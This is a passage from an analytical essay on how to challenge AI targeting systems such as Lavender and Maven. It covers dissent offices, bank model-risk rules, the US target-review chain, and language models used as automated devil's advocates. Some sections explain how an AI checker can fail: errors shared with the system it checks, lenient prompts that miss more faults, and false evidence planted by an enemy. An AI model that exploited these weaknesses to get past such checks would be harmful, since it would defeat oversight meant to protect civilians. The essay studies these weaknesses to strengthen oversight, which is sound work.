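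It would also collect what Treger calls "intelligence on the intelligence", using system logs, documents and internal correspondence to study how the service works. For a target bank, the logs might show how long officers spend on each name, how often they reject one, and whether rejections fall when commanders demand more targets. B.'s recollection of 20 seconds per name could then be checked against the logs.

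The proposal is only a few lines long, and Treger does not specify how many trustees there would be, whom they would answer to, or whether they could stop anything. A trustee in Unit 8200 could in principle have seen Lavender's training data while the team was still assembling it, when a correction would have taken very little effort.

### How a challenge would proceed

Treger's faults suggest what to look for but not in what order. A challenge to a target generator could go through seven steps.

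1. **State the claim.** The challengers write down in one sentence what a nomination asserts, such as "this man belongs to the armed wing of Hamas", and compare it with the definition that commanders and lawyers approved. This gives them the leading argument that a bare score lacks.
2. **Check the labels.** They draw a sample of the people whom the training data label as militants and go back to the raw intelligence to see whether each one fits the sentence. They do the same for people labelled as civilians.
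3. **Test the signatures.** For each important trait, they ask who else has it. They run the model on teachers, nurses and aid workers whose jobs they know, and then remove one trait at a time to see which names drop out.
4. **Repeat the accuracy test.** They find out who judged the original sample, by what definition and at what threshold. They then draw a new sample and give it to reviewers who cannot see the scores.
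5. **Follow the links.** A name becomes a target only when databases connect it to a phone and a house. The challengers check how often those connections are wrong or out of date.
6. **Watch the system in use.** They examine how long approvals take, why officers reject names, and who changes the threshold and when.
7. **Start again after a change.** A new definition, threshold or data source, or a sudden change in the war, means that earlier results may no longer hold.

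Unit 8200's 90% estimate rested on several hundred names. Chance alone would not have distorted it much, since with 400 names the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. The threshold deserves more attention, because lowering it adds the people with the lowest confidence scores. Suppose 20,000 names clear the original threshold and 90% are correct, and a lower threshold adds 17,000 names, of which 70% are correct. The full list is then 81% correct. A commander who still relies on the 90% figure expects 3,700 wrong names, but the list contains 7,100.

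Errors can also compound when several models contribute to one target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how specialised models might do this, for example by recognising a voice, a face or a vehicle, with each giving a likelihood rather than a yes or no. If a nomination needs three such results to be right, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all three are right only 86% of the time. A team that tested each model separately could miss this higher combined error rate.

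The remedy should depend on the fault. If the labels are wrong, the office or the commander it advises could order the team to correct them and retrain the model. If the signatures catch too many civilians, they could order a narrower definition or a higher threshold. They could also have an unreliable data source removed. If nobody knows how accurate the system is, or if conditions have changed so much that the old test is no longer valid, they should suspend it, perhaps only for junior militants, where the evidence is weakest. Any such order has to cover names already in the bank, or aircraft could keep striking targets that the corrected system would no longer nominate.

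### Civil defence workers in the training data

A source who worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The source said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, who fight fires and pull people from collapsed buildings. The source did not consider them militants.

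The claim rests on this one anonymous source, though the source was close to the work. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, repeats it but notes that *Fortune* could not verify the officers' accounts, and the army denies using AI to identify militants at all. B.'s account of civil defence workers appearing on the list under a broader definition lends the claim some support, but it may describe a different fault. Commanders can narrow a definition they have widened, but a model trained on the wrong people will keep making the mistake until someone retrains it.

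The mistake would also affect people other than civil defence workers. Suppose these workers often call a ministry dispatcher, ring many strangers after air raids and belong to large neighbourhood WhatsApp groups. If the training data label them as militants, the model will treat each of those habits as a sign of militancy. It will then give higher scores to ambulance drivers, municipal engineers and volunteers with similar habits, even if none of them appears in the training data.

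The source made the same point in the Spanish version of Abraham's article, calling the decision "dramatic" because it brought in many people whose communications looked like those of civilians. The source added that this held even if one thought the civil defence workers deserved to die. A dissenter could therefore show the fault without first settling who is a legitimate target.

To measure the effect, the team would remove the workers from the militant examples, retrain the model and score the population again. Anyone whose score fell from above the threshold to below it had been listed because of the faulty labels. If 2,000 people fell below it, one finding would have identified them all, including many the dissenters had never heard of. Name-by-name review might have missed them, because a reviewer with the same loose idea of a Hamas operative would approve a civil defence worker's name.

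The 90% figure may have the same weakness. Abraham reports that Unit 8200's sample tested whether people had an "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its armed wing. If the checkers shared the trainers' definition, they would have counted civil defence workers as correct results. Treger gives a similar but more general warning that staff can, without any bad intent, design training sets and trials that "prove" a capability they already believe in.

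The figure of 2,000 is invented, and the real one could be far smaller. Nobody has published how many civil defence workers were in the data, and a few dozen among thousands of examples might have changed very little. Some people who fell below the threshold might also be real militants. If commanders want a fixed number of targets, they can lower the threshold until 2,000 other names replace those removed. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, so an order to retrain Lavender would have achieved little unless it also kept the army from lowering the threshold.

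### The Dutch forecast audit

At least one dissent office has already tried to measure its service's work as a whole. In a footnote, Treger describes an experiment in which the Dutch devil's advocate counted the service's forecasts and recorded which units made them, what kind they were, how far ahead they reached and whether they came true. More than 80% did, which Treger calls surprising. A team's resources made no decisive difference to the quality of its forecasts. The complexity of the subject mattered more, for example whether a forecast concerned weapons or geopolitics.

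Treger does not say how many forecasts there were or how the team judged vague ones, and 80% would be less impressive if many of the forecasts predicted no change. But a reviewer who examined reports one at a time could not have learned that extra resources made so little difference.

Target nominations are harder to audit than forecasts, which usually have a date by which people can see whether they came true. After an air strike, the army may never find out whether the dead man belonged to Hamas, especially if it presumes that he did because he was on the list. An auditor would have to look for independent evidence, such as captured membership records or prisoners' statements, and would find it for only some of the names.

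Reviewing the process also makes sense only if a better process leads to better results. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, tested this on 105 assessments by Dutch military analysts in training. The more rigorous assessments were more often right about what would happen, but rigour was only weakly related to the precision of the probabilities. This modestly supports Treger, although the evidence comes from trainees who wrote their assessments by hand.

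The Dutch office has since moved closer to what Treger proposes. Claver explains that reviewing written assessments is not enough to evaluate algorithmic tools, so the office has also begun to examine data inputs, data models and algorithms. Claver does not describe a case in which the office found a fault in a model and the service fixed it.

### Effective challenge in banks

American bank supervisors have worked out the idea in much more detail. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ask banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". Objective and informed critics should look for a model's limitations and be able to get it changed. These critics need incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives are stronger when they are separate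 from the model's developers. Competence includes knowledge of the business as well as of statistics, and influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior managers.

The 2011 guidance covers a model's data, calculations and reports, and calls for checks before first use and at least once a year afterwards. If reviewers find significant deficiencies, the bank should fix them before using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints until then.

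The Federal Reserve and OCC also explain that a bank cannot leave the challenge to a model's users, because users seldom object to a result that benefits them. Officers whose commanders are shouting for targets are similarly more likely to complain about militants the machine missed than about civilians it included.

Another recommendation is to track overrides, cases in which a person rejects the model's output, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs work. Lavender's users produced such data every day. Their only check was that the target was male. The Spanish version of Abraham's article explains that this check rested on the assumption that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, since the armed wings had no women. If a count had found 50 women in every 1,000 names, it would have been reasonable to guess that dozens of men were there through similar mistakes, such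 as a phone that had passed to a relative. No such count is public, though making one would have taken almost no effort.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still calls for expertise, independence and standing. But it sets no fixed annual review, and the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. It also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validating it, provided the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers extra controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring the guidance, and that the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. It would apply to a classifier like Lavender if a bank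 used one, but not to a language model that summarised the evidence on each target.

Effective challenge can also fail when people are in a hurry. In January 2012, nine months after the original guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of a trading portfolio in London. The bank's own inquiry reported in 2013 that the trading unit had pressured the model reviewers, who may have been more willing to overlook flaws as a result. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion.

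JPMorgan at least found out that its model was wrong, because the losses were its own. When a target model is wrong, it mainly harms people outside the army, and the army may never learn of the mistake. Banks also have outside supervisors, whereas the Control Department is part of the directorate whose work it would review.

### Institutional oversight and weapons reviews

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that their presence makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency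 could adopt the algorithm.

Under such a rule, the Israeli army would have needed evidence that an officer could catch Lavender's mistakes in 20 seconds. A dissent office could demand and test that evidence, but it could not supply the democratic review that Green wants, which would be very difficult for any secret programme. Green was writing mainly about civilian government, where an agency can usually postpone a new system without risking defeat in a war.

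Armed forces already accept legal review of new weapons before use. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, but the United States reviews new weapons under its own rules. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Even if it does, a legal review before adoption would have left much about Lavender unresolved, because its threshold and definition of a militant kept changing during the war.

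### Who tests American targeting models

Several American bodies test military AI, but none is a dissent office. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's image-recognition work in 2023 and the following year began a pilot to accredit such models against a common standard. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office develops testing methods and tools, but it also advocates for the software, as Stanley's testimony to Congress showed. The armed services have their own test organisations.

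The most independent tester is the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, and it reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The other testers remained, but they mostly belong to organisations that build, buy or use the systems.

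Testing also covers only part of a system-level challenge. A tester might show that a model finds lorries in satellite images as often as its specification requires. A dissenter would also ask whether a lorry outside a house is a good reason to call the house a command post.

### Access, skill and capture

A challenger needs the training data, the logs and preferably the model, all of which the producing units control. The Dutch office formally has full access to its service's information, yet Claver lists keeping access to data and systems among the office's main challenges since the mid-2010s. Vendors of commercial software may also withhold code, data and methods. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this but still expects banks to understand a purchased model and monitor its results.

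Some tests require only permission to run the system. A challenger could give a model two invented profiles that are identical except that one man has changed his phone, and compare the scores. But these tests would not have directly revealed that someone had labelled civil defence workers as militants. A challenger has to see the labels to find that kind of error, and a service that refuses to show them makes the most useful part of the challenge impossible.

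Lack of skill is a more manageable problem. Treger admits that the Control Department is falling behind technically, which Kobi Michael also notes in the INSS review, and Claver considers technical literacy a significant challenge for the Dutch office. But challenging the system takes a handful of specialists, while reviewing targets name by name might take hundreds of readers. Not all of the expertise is mathematical, either. Someone had to know who works for Gaza's Internal Security Ministry to spot the civil defence problem, and an Arabic speaker who knew Gaza well might have seen it sooner than a data scientist.

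Capture is harder to prevent. Treger's trustees would see a great deal by sitting with the developers, but would also depend on the developers for goodwill and perhaps for promotion. The Federal Reserve and OCC allow developers and users to do some validation, as long as an independent party reviews it critically and does further checks. In Aman, trustees could similarly collect the evidence while the Control Department judged it.

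When the Dutch office began to assess the organisation, according to Claver, some departments saw its findings as management oversight rather than peer review. They had some reason to, because from 2012 the office also had to design a system that linked budgets to intelligence requirements. A unit that expects an auditor's figures to affect its budget has a motive to hide its mistakes. Treger's "intelligence on the intelligence" carries the same risk, since one of its purposes is to help commanders allocate resources. The Control Department's earlier difficulties outside the field of estimates suggest that Aman's units would not welcome it either.

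Even with full access, the office could not resolve some disputes. Abraham's sources say that after 7 October 2023 the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever their rank. A dissent office could show that Lavender's labels did not match that decision. But if commanders knowingly chose a definition that included civil defence workers, the disagreement would be about law and policy, and better data would not resolve it. The office would also miss one-off errors, such as a mistyped address, because they share no cause with other mistakes.

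The workload of challenging the system depends on how often the system changes, not on how many names it produces. The army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Seven people could have checked 400 training labels within that time, spending an hour on each and finishing in just over seven working days, provided the office already had access and people who knew the data. The army could still have corrected the list after a finding in the sixth week, but by then Israeli attacks had killed some 15,000 people, according to Gaza's health ministry.

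## The case for automated challengers

A system-level challenge will not find a mistyped address in a single nomination, and people cannot check every nomination individually. The argument for automated challengers is that if one machine can propose 1,000 targets a day, another can search for reasons to doubt each of them.

The Control Department's own literature contains an early version of the idea. In the Maarachot book, Treger writes that automated analysis could "level the playing field" between the department and the much larger research arm without substantially more resources. Researchers often base an estimate on a few "golden reports", and a challenger usually studies the same ones. Treger suggests that software could instead search all the data for anomalies and blind spots, which the department could develop into rival explanations. The software could also follow outside experts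 and identify ideas they discuss but the service does not.

Treger had intelligence estimates in mind. If a search of a year's intelligence on Hezbollah turns up six anomalies, a small department can investigate them all. The same search of a target bank might turn up thousands, so software would have to do more of the dissenter's job, including deciding which anomalies a person should investigate.

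### Challenging one nomination

Suppose a generating system nominates a two-storey house as a command post. The challenger would first list the records that support the nomination: a militant's phone connected from the house on eleven nights, a drone image from March shows two vans outside, and an informant mentioned the street last year. This list has to come from the data the generating system used, not from a language model's guess at the reasons. If the generating system cannot supply the records, that is itself grounds for objecting to the target.

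The challenger would then look for evidence against each record. It could compare the voice on the phone's recent calls with the voice on older ones, in case someone else now uses the phone. It could also look for images newer than the one from March, and check aid agencies' lists and local social media for signs that the building has become a shelter or a clinic.

Next it would write the case against the target, for example that the phone has had a different user since May, that all eleven nights were before then, and that an aid agency listed the house as a shelter in June. It should give both sides on one page, unlike an opposite-case paper, and link to the records, because an officer may have only half an hour to read it.

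Finally, the challenger would rank its objections and send the strongest to a person, who could reject the nomination, confirm it or ask for more intelligence. The ranking should favour objections specific to the case over those that would fit almost every entry on the list.

Current models can do a good deal of this work. Mathematics is a clean test of how well they find faults in an argument. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), which used 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, GPT-OSS-120B missed 14% of the flawed proofs and wrongly objected to 14% of the sound ones when the researchers combined several prompts. Anyone can download this model, so an army could run it on its own classified network. A challenger would probably do worse on targets, because a target file, unlike a proof, may leave out a fact needed to check it.

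### Alerts about civilians

The most developed proposals for software of this kind come from CNA, an American research organisation that works for the armed forces. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) drew on several thousand incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In about half the cases, the supposed target was civilian, whereas American commanders in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine target.

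Lewis and Ilachinski propose four alerts as a starting point:

- **Passers-by.** Software watches for people entering the area around a target while the crew is concentrating on the target itself.
- **Changes since the estimate.** Software compares the images behind the original estimate of civilian harm with newer ones, and points out details such as extra vehicles beside a building.
- **Swapped vehicles.** Software warns that the car now under surveillance is not the one the crew started following.
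- **Protected symbols.** Software looks for a red cross, a red crescent or a similar sign. The Australian armed forces had already tried this in field experiments.

The first two alerts mainly protect bystanders and would leave a wrong nomination in the bank, but the other two can show that the target itself is wrong. None of the four would detect that a civil defence worker merely communicates like a militant. Lewis and Ilachinski recognise that kind of mistake, in which someone's appearance or behaviour misleads the observer, but they chose narrow, well-defined tasks because AI handled those best in 2022. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) extended the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, which could be used to look for less predictable signs of danger to civilians. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts more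 than 2,000 incidents into 12 pathways to harm, which could serve as a checklist for a challenger.

Palantir has built part of an automated challenger. Its Collateral Concern Check, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, searches within a set distance of a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. The customer chooses the distance and most of the data, though the search always includes the American No Strike List of protected sites. An optional AI tool can also scan photographs, documents and social media for signs of civilians. The check shows a planner what is near the target, but it does not test whether the target itself has been correctly identified, for example as a command post.

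### Language models as devil's advocates

An objection is useful only if it improves the reader's decision. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first experiment to test this with language models. It asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each group received a prediction from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately skewed by leaving Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences out of its training data. The experiment resembles the target-bank problem more than its subject suggests.

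In most groups, GPT-3.5 then played devil's advocate. It argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's majority, either once at the start or throughout. Only the version that argued against the AI's prediction throughout made groups significantly more accurate, by 0.135 on a standardised scale (p = 0.047). Because four versions were tested, a result that close to the usual cut-off could easily be luck.

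The details are even less encouraging for targeting. No version of the advocate significantly reduced the groups' reliance on the AI when it was wrong. The improvement came mainly on the kinds of defendant in the training data, and the advocate gave no reliable help on the kind that was missing, where the AI was right only 37.5% of the time. Chiang and colleagues suggest one reason is that they gave the advocate the AI's predictions but no information about how they had trained the AI. A dissent office could avoid this by giving its automated challenger what it learns from challenging the system. If it found that Lavender's training data contained few junior militants, for example, it could instruct the challenger to examine nominations of junior men more closely.

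Newer models have produced a much larger effect in a different task. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates. Each person held information the others lacked, so a group could identify the right candidate only by pooling it. GPT-5 followed the chat without access to the candidates' ratings and posted a message when it judged that one would help. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

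GPT-5 played devil's advocate, summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three. The task also depended on people knowing different things. An imagery analyst, an Arabic linguist and a lawyer discussing one file may meet that condition, but an officer alone with a score has nobody to pool information with.

Rank matters too, because a junior analyst may hesitate to question a target that a commander wants. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant reported feeling less isolated when an AI also disagreed with the seniors. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 24 groups of three seniors and one junior. When the AI wrote its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and people's satisfaction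 improved. In another condition, the junior could send the AI a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors then took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. This result is a reason for caution about letting analysts send their objections through an automated challenger, although it concerns how people felt and not whether they decided well.

Each of these experiments involved a few decisions and plenty of discussion, so they give little idea of how an officer would respond to the fortieth objection of a shift.

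### When both machines make the same mistake

An automated challenger is of little use if it tends to be wrong about the same cases as the system it checks. The broadest measurement of this among language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. When some models were used to grade others, the graders accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

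The pattern persists in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

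*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)*

For three judges, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Correlated errors could have serious consequences for a target bank. Suppose the nominator and the challenger are each wrong 8% of the time. The challenger will miss eight of every 100 wrong nominations if their errors are independent, but about 60 if their errors correlate at 0.56.

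Choosing a very different model as the challenger helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small downloadable ones, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. At that accuracy, a small model would miss more than four in ten of a leading model's errors and object to about a third of its correct answers.

Polling many models and following the majority doesn't help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time. A dissent office might therefore treat a lone objection as a reason to call in a person, instead of letting the other 14 models outvote it. This would not catch errors that every model makes. In *When Does Combining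 Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 5.2% of problems on a mathematics test, more than twice the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models, though the figure rests on only 17 problems.

Using different checking methods may be more useful than using different models. *Theoria* (2026) compares its checker, which tests an argument through a series of rewrites, with two that judge the argument as a whole. When at least one of two checkers got a problem wrong, both got it wrong only 14% to 36% of the time. Accepting only answers on which Theoria and one of the other checkers agreed gave 95% to 96% reliability but settled fewer than half the problems. In a target bank, people would review the unsettled cases.

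People may also be the best source of independent judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

All these figures compare language models with one another. Lavender, as the officers described it, rated people from patterns in data, and a language model reading intercepted messages would probably make different mistakes. The figures apply better to Maven, which already includes language models. But even systems with different designs can make the same error if they share data. If a database still links a phone to its previous owner, any challenger that relies on that database will confirm the mistake.

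### More objections than readers

Suppose a generating system makes 1,000 nominations a day, the challenger flags 20% of them, and a person needs 30 minutes to review each flag. Reviewing the 200 flags would take 100 hours, or 13 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing all 1,000 files at the same pace would take 63 people, so the challenger cuts the review time by 80%. If the system made 1,000 nominations an hour, day and night, reviewing the flags alone would take 300 people a day.

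A flag rate of 20% is realistic. If 90% of nominations are correct, as Unit 8200 estimated for Lavender, 100 of the 1,000 are wrong. A challenger with the error rates from the mathematics test would flag 86 of those, along with 126 of the 900 correct ones. About 41% of its 212 flags would be justified. Most objections would therefore be mistaken, and a reader might start to dismiss them as quickly as other officers approve targets.

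If the army assigns five readers instead of 13, they can handle 80 flags a day, and the backlog grows by 120 or more each day. They could get through every flag by spending about 12 minutes on each, but that may not be enough time to trace a phone's history. They could instead read only the 80 strongest flags each day. If the ranking were perfect, all 80 would concern wrong nominations, but if it were no better than chance, only about 32 would. Another language model could sort the flags first, but it might dismiss the good objections that the readers most need to see.

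Commanders could also give the challenger a more lenient prompt. In the proof-checking experiment, lenient prompts raised fewer false alarms than strict ones but missed more errors. A commander short of targets would probably prefer the lenient setting, so someone outside the targeting staff should make the choice, and a dissent office would be a natural candidate. It could test the challenger by planting nominations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the software flags.

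Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who led American air operations early in the Afghan war, doubts that checks for civilians suit a war with China. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such a war could involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, but his main reason was that many would be military sites far from civilians. If he is right, a search for nearby civilians would flag few of those sites, and reviewers could concentrate on the targets in cities.

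The United States has recently been cutting the staff who might read the flags. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools to do so, and that the department hired about 166 people for the wider effort, which it later abandoned. The Intercept (2026) reports that the civilian-harm team at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has shrunk from ten people to one. At 30 minutes per flag, ten people could read 160 in an eight-hour day, and one person could read 16.

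### What the challenger can see

A challenger that rereads the nominator's file can find contradictions and old dates, but it cannot find a clinic that the file does not mention. To do that, it needs information that the nominator lacked or ignored.

Some of that information is already in the service's databases, but a generating system built to find militants may use only the fields that suggest militancy. A challenger could search the rest for a man's payslips, hospital shifts or calls about spare parts for an ambulance. New information may also arrive after the nomination, which is why Lewis and Ilachinski want software to compare old images with recent ones.

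But armies collect far less about civilians than about their enemies. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, by a former staff member of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, calls this a "civilian data deficit". It finds no dedicated American funding for AI that protects civilians, in a year when the Pentagon's AI budget exceeded $13 billion. Lewis and Ilachinski note that studies of daily life around a target tend to include the locations of threats but not of civilians or aid groups.

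Missing data can make a challenger misleading. Palantir's check would find no school near a target if the No Strike List omitted the school and the customer had added no better source. The planner would see a clean result, and might trust the target more than if nobody had run the check. Crootof thinks outdated or inadequate data probably led to the American strike on the school in Minab. A challenger should therefore report how old its sources are and which ones it could not search, so that planners do not mistake "no evidence found" for evidence of safety.

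Outside sources can fill some of the gaps, but an enemy can plant false evidence in them. An armed group that learns how the challenger works could announce a fictitious clinic online or paint a red crescent on a weapons store. Lewis and Ilachinski accept that a symbol does not prove a site is protected, and would use it only to alert a person. That person may then need a drone to check the building again, and the targeting staff may want the same drone to find the next target.

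## The case for keeping challenge at the single target

Challenging the system may improve a whole list, and an automated challenger may pick out its weakest entries, but someone still has to decide whether to attack a particular house. Armed forces and their critics both hold that the evidence for that house must be open to challenge before the attack. Armed forces say their staff already examine each target. Their critics think this examination has become a formality, and that an army should produce no more targets than people can contest.

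### The duty to verify

Both groups accept the rule in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977). It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military, and not civilians, civilian objects or specially protected sites such as hospitals. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military.

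Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but Brian Hudson (2026) points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that customary law imposes both duties on every state. In its law of war manual, the Pentagon also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets. Since a 2023 revision, the manual has instructed commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

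Using a reliable system does not fulfil this duty by itself. Suppose software nominates 100 houses as command posts, and careful testing suggests that 95 of the nominations are right. The planner has good reason to take the list seriously but still doesn't know which five are wrong. If a new satellite image would show a playground behind one of the houses, and the planner could get it in ten minutes, Article 57 requires the planner to look. The system's record can count as part of the verification, but it doesn't justify skipping an easy check.

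The law does not require certainty. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. No treaty specifies how long a planner must spend or how many sources must agree. A crew under fire may lawfully attack on much weaker evidence than a staff planning next week's strikes.

Most of the disagreement is about who is to blame for a shortage of time. An army might say that with 1,000 nominations in a day, it could spend only a few minutes on each. Critics reply that the army chose to generate that many and to act on them that day. Their argument is strongest for a building that will still be there tomorrow, because the army can wait, and much weaker for a missile crew preparing to fire.

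### What officials say about human review

In its 2024 reply to the Lavender investigation, the Israeli army said that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" of identified targets. The reply, as quoted by The Conversation, added that analysts verify that each target meets the relevant definitions under international law. The claim is strong because it covers the evidence as well as the final decision. If analysts do this for every name, Israel already has a way to challenge single targets.

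An army could describe two different checks as "independent" examinations. An analyst might start from the raw intelligence, without seeing the machine's recommendation, and arrive at the same house. Or the analyst might see the recommendation first and look for an obvious reason to reject it. The second check is much quicker and much less likely to find a mistake.

The officers' accounts of 20-second checks suggest that some reviews were not even the second kind. The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". The army's statement and the officers' accounts could both be true, because the army describes what analysts must do and the officers describe what some of them did.

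American officials make a narrower claim. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in March 2026 that the military was using advanced AI tools in the Iran war but said that humans made the final targeting decisions, according to Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war*. The Pentagon has also said it does not want to eliminate human oversight of attacks, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that there is "never a situation where a human's not in the loop" when the military uses a weapon.

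A person can make the final decision without examining the evidence, so these assurances could be accurate and the critics' complaint could still hold. The assurances are also hard to check from outside. The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, told NOTUS that he did not know enough about the Pentagon's use of AI to say whether a person always approves strikes, and that he was not looking for that level of detail. Democratic lawmakers, however, asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter quoted by Common Dreams whether people review AI output and "at what point".

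The Pentagon may not always be able to tell whether AI was used in a strike. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said this was impossible to determine, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If the records do not show whether software contributed to a target, they are unlikely to show whether anyone questioned that contribution.

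### The American review chain

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual and related instructions describe a fuller process than "a human decides". A warehouse that analysts suspect of storing missile parts would pass through roughly these steps, although some of them overlap in practice:

1. **Target development.** Analysts study what the enemy depends on, select the warehouse and build an electronic file with its location, function, images and sources. Maven saves much of its time here. A colleague can object that the evidence would fit an ordinary warehouse just as well, and at this stage dropping the target costs almost nothing.
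2. **Vetting.** Intelligence agencies outside the command review the file. They check that the building is where the file places it and does what the file describes. An agency can disagree with the identification or say that the evidence is too thin or too old. Vetting does not cover the lawfulness of an attack.
3. **Validation.** The command's staff ask whether destroying the warehouse would still serve the commander's aims, and whether it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. They also check for conflicts with other operations. Someone can object here that the enemy has emptied the building, or that watching it would be more useful than bombing it.
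4. **Legal advice.** A military lawyer considers the file and the estimate of civilian harm. The lawyer can advise against the attack or ask for more evidence, but the decision belongs to the commander.
5. **Approval.** A commander with authority over that kind of target accepts or rejects it. Higher expected civilian harm generally sends the decision to someone more senior. The crew must still identify the target before firing, and can stop if it sees children in the yard.

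These steps suit targets that planners choose in advance. When a vehicle appears unexpectedly, a smaller group has to find it, identify it, check that an attack would be lawful and approve it, perhaps within minutes. Outside agencies will rarely have time to vet the file.

Vetting comes closest to the work of a dissent office. It has one advantage over an opposite-case paper, which may arrive when nobody has a decision to make. Vetting happens before the attack and concerns the exact target the commander is about to approve.

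But the people in this chain have a different job from the Control Department's. A vetter answers set questions about a file, and nobody has to make the best case that the warehouse stores flour. If the vetter finds no fault, the target moves forward, so a hurried review favors approval. The vetter may also belong to the agency that supplied the images. Someone who finds that a warehouse was wrongly selected has no particular duty to ask why the system picked it, whereas a dissent office can spend a month on that question.

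The chain has also relied on informal disagreement. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check one another. AI may take the same factors into account, he said, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision. Planning with AI may also leave out the engineer who would once have mentioned that the warehouse has no loading dock.

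More targets also pass through the chain. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as staff could process before Maven. Each target got less attention unless planners had vetted many of the sites long before the war or the number of vetters also rose tenfold. Earlier vetting can also go out of date, as apparently happened with the school in Minab.

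### Caps, tiers and delays

If the problem is that software produces targets faster than people can examine them, the most direct remedy is to produce fewer. A daily cap would make the number of nominations depend on the number of reviewers:

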